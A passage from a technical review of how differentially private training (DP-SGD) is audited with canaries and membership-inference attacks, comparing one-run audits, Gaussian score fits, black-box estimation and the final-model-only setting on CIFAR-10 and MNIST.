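| The same models | Single (ε, δ) pair | 1.07 |
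| A separate half | Single (ε, δ) pair | 0.18 |

Only the last row gives a formally valid lower bound. Most published figures for tight audits use both shortcuts, so they are better read as estimates of leakage than as proofs.

### Adversaries who see every update

The first audits of DP-SGD found much less leakage than the bounds allow. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) reviews this history. Jayaraman and Evans attacked final models in 2019 and found a large gap. In 2020, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea narrowed it slightly by designing the canary to be easy to detect and starting every run from the same initial weights. In 2021, Nasr et al. gave the adversary all the powers the analysis assumes, including access to every noisy update and a free choice of dataset, and measured leakage that matched the accountant's bound. In 2023, Nasr et al. matched the bound on natural datasets, although the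 adversary still saw every update and could choose the canary's gradient.

These results agree with the theory, since the composed bound is exact when the norm of the target's clipped gradient equals the clipping threshold at every step. Any remaining gap for this adversary must therefore come from the attack or the statistical estimation.

The amount of computation the experiments needed was still a problem. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), the 2023 method needs only two training runs but audits a single step.

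### Many canaries in one run

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed in 2023 how to audit a training algorithm's privacy with a single run. The auditor prepares thousands of canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it. After training, the auditor guesses the coin flips for the canaries with the most extreme scores and abstains on the rest. If training satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), so a high share of correct guesses is evidence that ε is large.

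This method is loose for Gaussian noise. With μ = 1.67, for example, the most confident fifth of the guesses are right about 97% of the time, which implies only ε ≥ 3.5. The most confident 1% are wrong about once in 300, which would imply ε ≥ 5.7, but with 5,000 canaries that 1% is 50 guesses. Even if all 50 are right, the auditor can prove only that the accuracy is above 94%, or ε ≥ 2.8. For δ above zero, the analysis also adds a penalty that grows with the number of canaries times δ.

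Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri improved the method by using the trade-off function f in place of a single (ε, δ) pair. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also models how the auditor selects guesses. It compares the audit with an idealised one in which each canary passes through its own independent copy of the worst-case pair of distributions for f. In the idealised audit, a guess based on an output with privacy loss L is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|L|). The auditor keeps the r guesses with the largest |L| out of n, so the probability of making at most u mistakes follows from the distribution of the r largest values. If that probability is below 5%, the auditor rejects f.

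Xiang and colleagues tested this on the subsampled Gaussian mechanism itself, with n separate secret bits in place of a neural network. With a million bits, the results were:

| Sampling rate q | True ε | Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski | Xiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 1.88 | 0.52 | 1.83 |

The gap was wider in real training. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, with 1,000 canaries and access to every update, the paper's method gave a lower bound on ε of 4.6, compared with 1.1 for the original method. The audit is tight only for simple mechanisms with many test bits, despite the paper's title.

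Their theorem also assumes that learning which of the other guesses were right doesn't make the remaining guess easier than f allows, and an auditor can't always check this. Xiang and colleagues give a counterexample, a mechanism that publishes all the secret bits with probability δ and otherwise publishes nothing. If most guesses are right, the mechanism must have published the bits, so the last guess is right too. They argue that real training doesn't behave like this, which is plausible when each canary affects its own coordinate and the noise is independent across coordinates. But an auditor of unfamiliar code can't assume the noise is independent.

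#### Using the scores themselves

Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, point out that turning each score into a yes-or-no guess discards information. They give each canary a gradient with a single non-zero entry and length C, the clipping norm. The canary's score is the sum of the noisy gradient's values at that entry over all T steps, divided by √T. In units of C, the score follows N(0, σ²) if the canary is absent and is approximately normal with mean q√T and variance σ² + q(1 − q) if it is present. The auditor estimates the two means and two standard deviations from the canaries, builds a 95% confidence region for these four numbers, and reports the smallest ε over that region.

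They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier for 2,500 steps with σ ≈ 2.62, q ≈ 0.082 and 5,000 canaries. To find out whether the audit detects real errors, they also introduced three bugs while still claiming ε = 8:

| Training code | True ε | Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski | Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Twice the planned steps | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
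| Twice the planned sampling rate | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |
| Noise set for half the clipping norm | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |

An audit detects a bug only if its lower bound exceeds 8. The original method detected none of the three bugs, the second detected two, and the Gaussian fit detected all three. With 100 canaries, the Gaussian fit also gave a tighter bound than the other methods did with nearly 2,500.

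Summing the readings is slightly less accurate than the best test, which adds up privacy losses and so gives extra weight to rare large outputs. In this run the two score distributions are about 1.56 standard deviations apart. That corresponds roughly to ε ≈ 7.5, so this audit could not reach ε = 8 even with unlimited canaries. Most of the remaining gap comes from error in estimating the four numbers.

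The confidence level also depends on the Gaussian model. A few thousand canaries are enough to check the shape of the middle of the distribution, but not the one-in-100-million outputs that determine ε at δ = 10⁻⁵, so a noise generator with faulty tails could pass this audit.

### Estimating the curve without knowing the mechanism

Askin, Dette and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting*, estimate the whole trade-off function without assuming anything about its shape. They run a mechanism many times on each of two neighbouring datasets and estimate the two output densities with smoothed histograms. They then estimate the trade-off function using a likelihood ratio test on these densities, with a small random shift in the threshold, and prove that the estimate converges to the true function as the number of runs grows.

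To check a claimed trade-off curve, the audit first finds the point where the estimated curve falls furthest below it. It then estimates both error rates at that point by drawing fresh samples and training a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each output by a majority vote of the most similar ones. This gives a small square that should contain the true pair of error rates, and the audit reports a violation only if the whole square lies below the claimed curve. With enough samples, it detected violations in a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1 that was claimed to have μ = 0.5, and in a ten-step DP-SGD run whose claimed curve was for five steps.

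That DP-SGD run had one weight, ten records and batches of five. The classifier used between 1 million and 100 million samples. The constant in the width of the square grows exponentially with the number of output coordinates. The method suits small mechanisms that run in microseconds. For a neural network, an auditor would first have to reduce each run to one number, and would still need far too many runs.

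### Seeing only the final model

Many developers publish only the final weights, a situation researchers call the hidden-state setting. The standard guarantee still holds there, but it is less clear when hiding the updates strengthens it.

For a linear loss, the privacy of the final weights is known exactly when the updates are hidden. Each record's gradient is the same at every step, so the final weights depend only on the sum of the noisy updates. Annamalai cites a result of Choquette-Choo and co-workers that this is a Gaussian mechanism with noise variance Tσ², in which the target shifts the output by a binomial random number with T trials and probability q. With q = 0.01, σ = 1 and T = 1,000, the average shift is 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 31.6, so μ is about 0.32, compared with 0.41 when the adversary sees every update. At σ = 4, hiding the updates makes almost no difference,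 because √(e^(1/σ²) − 1) is already close to 1/σ. At σ = 0.5, it reduces μ in the middle of the curve from about 1.5 to about 0.6. Hiding the updates helps most at low noise, where an adversary who sees every update can pick out the rare revealing ones.

Other theorems cover losses that are smooth and strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single minimum. The loss of a neural network is not convex, and Annamalai proves that no improvement holds for every non-convex loss. His counterexample is a model with one weight whose gradient acts as a small program:

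1. It splits the current weight into a running total, stored in the large digits, and the latest noisy output, stored in the small ones.
2. It computes the privacy loss of the latest output.
3. It adds that loss to the running total and erases the output.

Clipping limits how much one record can move the weight, so the program spreads each change over a dataset of ten billion records. The final weight then contains the sum of all the privacy losses, up to rounding, which is all the best test needs. In 10,000 training runs, the leakage estimated from the final weight matched the accountant's figure at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 10. Some estimates were slightly above the bound because of sampling error, as they were reported without confidence intervals.

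Nobody would train a model with this loss, and Annamalai does not establish whether ordinary networks leak as much. But his result shows that any proof of better privacy for final models must use some property of the loss.

Experiments on ordinary networks have given mixed results. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) adapts attacks with chosen gradients to the hidden-state setting. According to Annamalai, the measured leakage was close to the bound when every record entered every batch, but well below it with random batches. Annamalai and a separate team also came close to the bound without sampling. Modi and colleagues cite both audits as evidence that nearly tight audits are possible for final models, but this is true only without subsampling. Both audits also used the statistical shortcuts described above.

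### Ordinary records

The most realistic adversary sees only the final model and can at most add a real input to the data. Modi and colleagues ran their 400-model audits in this setting, with ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Even with both shortcuts, which raise the estimates, they found much less leakage than the bound allows:

| Canary | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Image with a random wrong label | 0.47 | 2.45 |
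| Image altered to fool the model | 1.14 | 3.03 |
| Image built along the direction in which the data vary least | 2.93 | 3.46 |

The choice of canary changes the estimate sixfold on CIFAR-10, so a low estimate may only reflect a poor canary. In the digit experiment with a blank image, the estimated ε of 3.71 corresponds to μ ≈ 0.86 and an advantage of about 33%. A Gaussian curve at the stated ε would allow an advantage of 68%.

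The estimated ε also depends on how unusual a record is. Modi and colleagues coloured the MNIST digits so that three quarters of the images in each class had one colour and a quarter had the other. The estimated ε was 1.15 for a canary from the minority colour and 0.04 for one from the majority. An average over typical records would therefore hide most of the risk to people in small groups.

### Pessimistic bounds or weak attacks

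The bound probably overstates what ordinary attackers can achieve. It assumes a gradient of full length in a known direction at every step, whereas a real image's gradient changes direction and often shrinks as the model learns the image. It also assumes that the adversary knows every other record. For linear losses, hiding the updates from the adversary provably reduces leakage.

But privacy has looked strong before only because the attacks were weak. On the CIFAR-10 run that Agrawal and colleagues audited, better statistics alone raised the lower bound from 3.33 to 6.65. HAMP, a defence without a privacy proof, hides how confident a model is in its answers. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr broke it with an attack that uses only the predicted labels for shifted and mirrored copies of an image. Modi and colleagues replicated the attack with 500 deliberately mislabelled images as canaries. Their replication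 found 28.5% of the canaries that were in the training data, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Modi and colleagues' own defence also shows that an estimate of zero against one set of attacks is little evidence about attacks outside that set. After every epoch, the defence drops the five records in each class with the largest gradients. This doesn't weaken the proved guarantee, because each record's score depends only on that record and the private model, so neighbouring datasets remain neighbours after filtering. With the filter, the estimated ε in the blank-image experiment falls from 3.71 to zero. Modi and colleagues then designed an attack with 500 chosen gradients and 600 smaller ones in the opposite direction. Without the filter, the two groups cancel and the estimated leakage of the whole group is 4.43. The filter drops the first group, so it no longer cancels the second, and the estimate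 rises to 27.26. These figures are for hundreds of records together, so they don't contradict the bound of 10 for one record. The attack needs control over gradients, and attempts to reproduce it with real inputs failed.

For an adversary who sees every update, better attacks and statistics have closed most of the gap, so it seems to have come mainly from weak audits rather than a loose bound. For an outsider with only the final weights, the true leakage of a typical record is probably well below the bound, particularly when σ is small. Nobody yet knows how far below, or which records are the exceptions. A developer who wants to state a guarantee should therefore quote the accountant's figure, even if every audit has come out lower. Audits are more useful for finding bugs, and the auditor should have as much access as possible, because a stronger attack detects smaller errors. *The Hitchhiker's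 Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* lists tight audits that use only ordinary records and the final model as an open problem.
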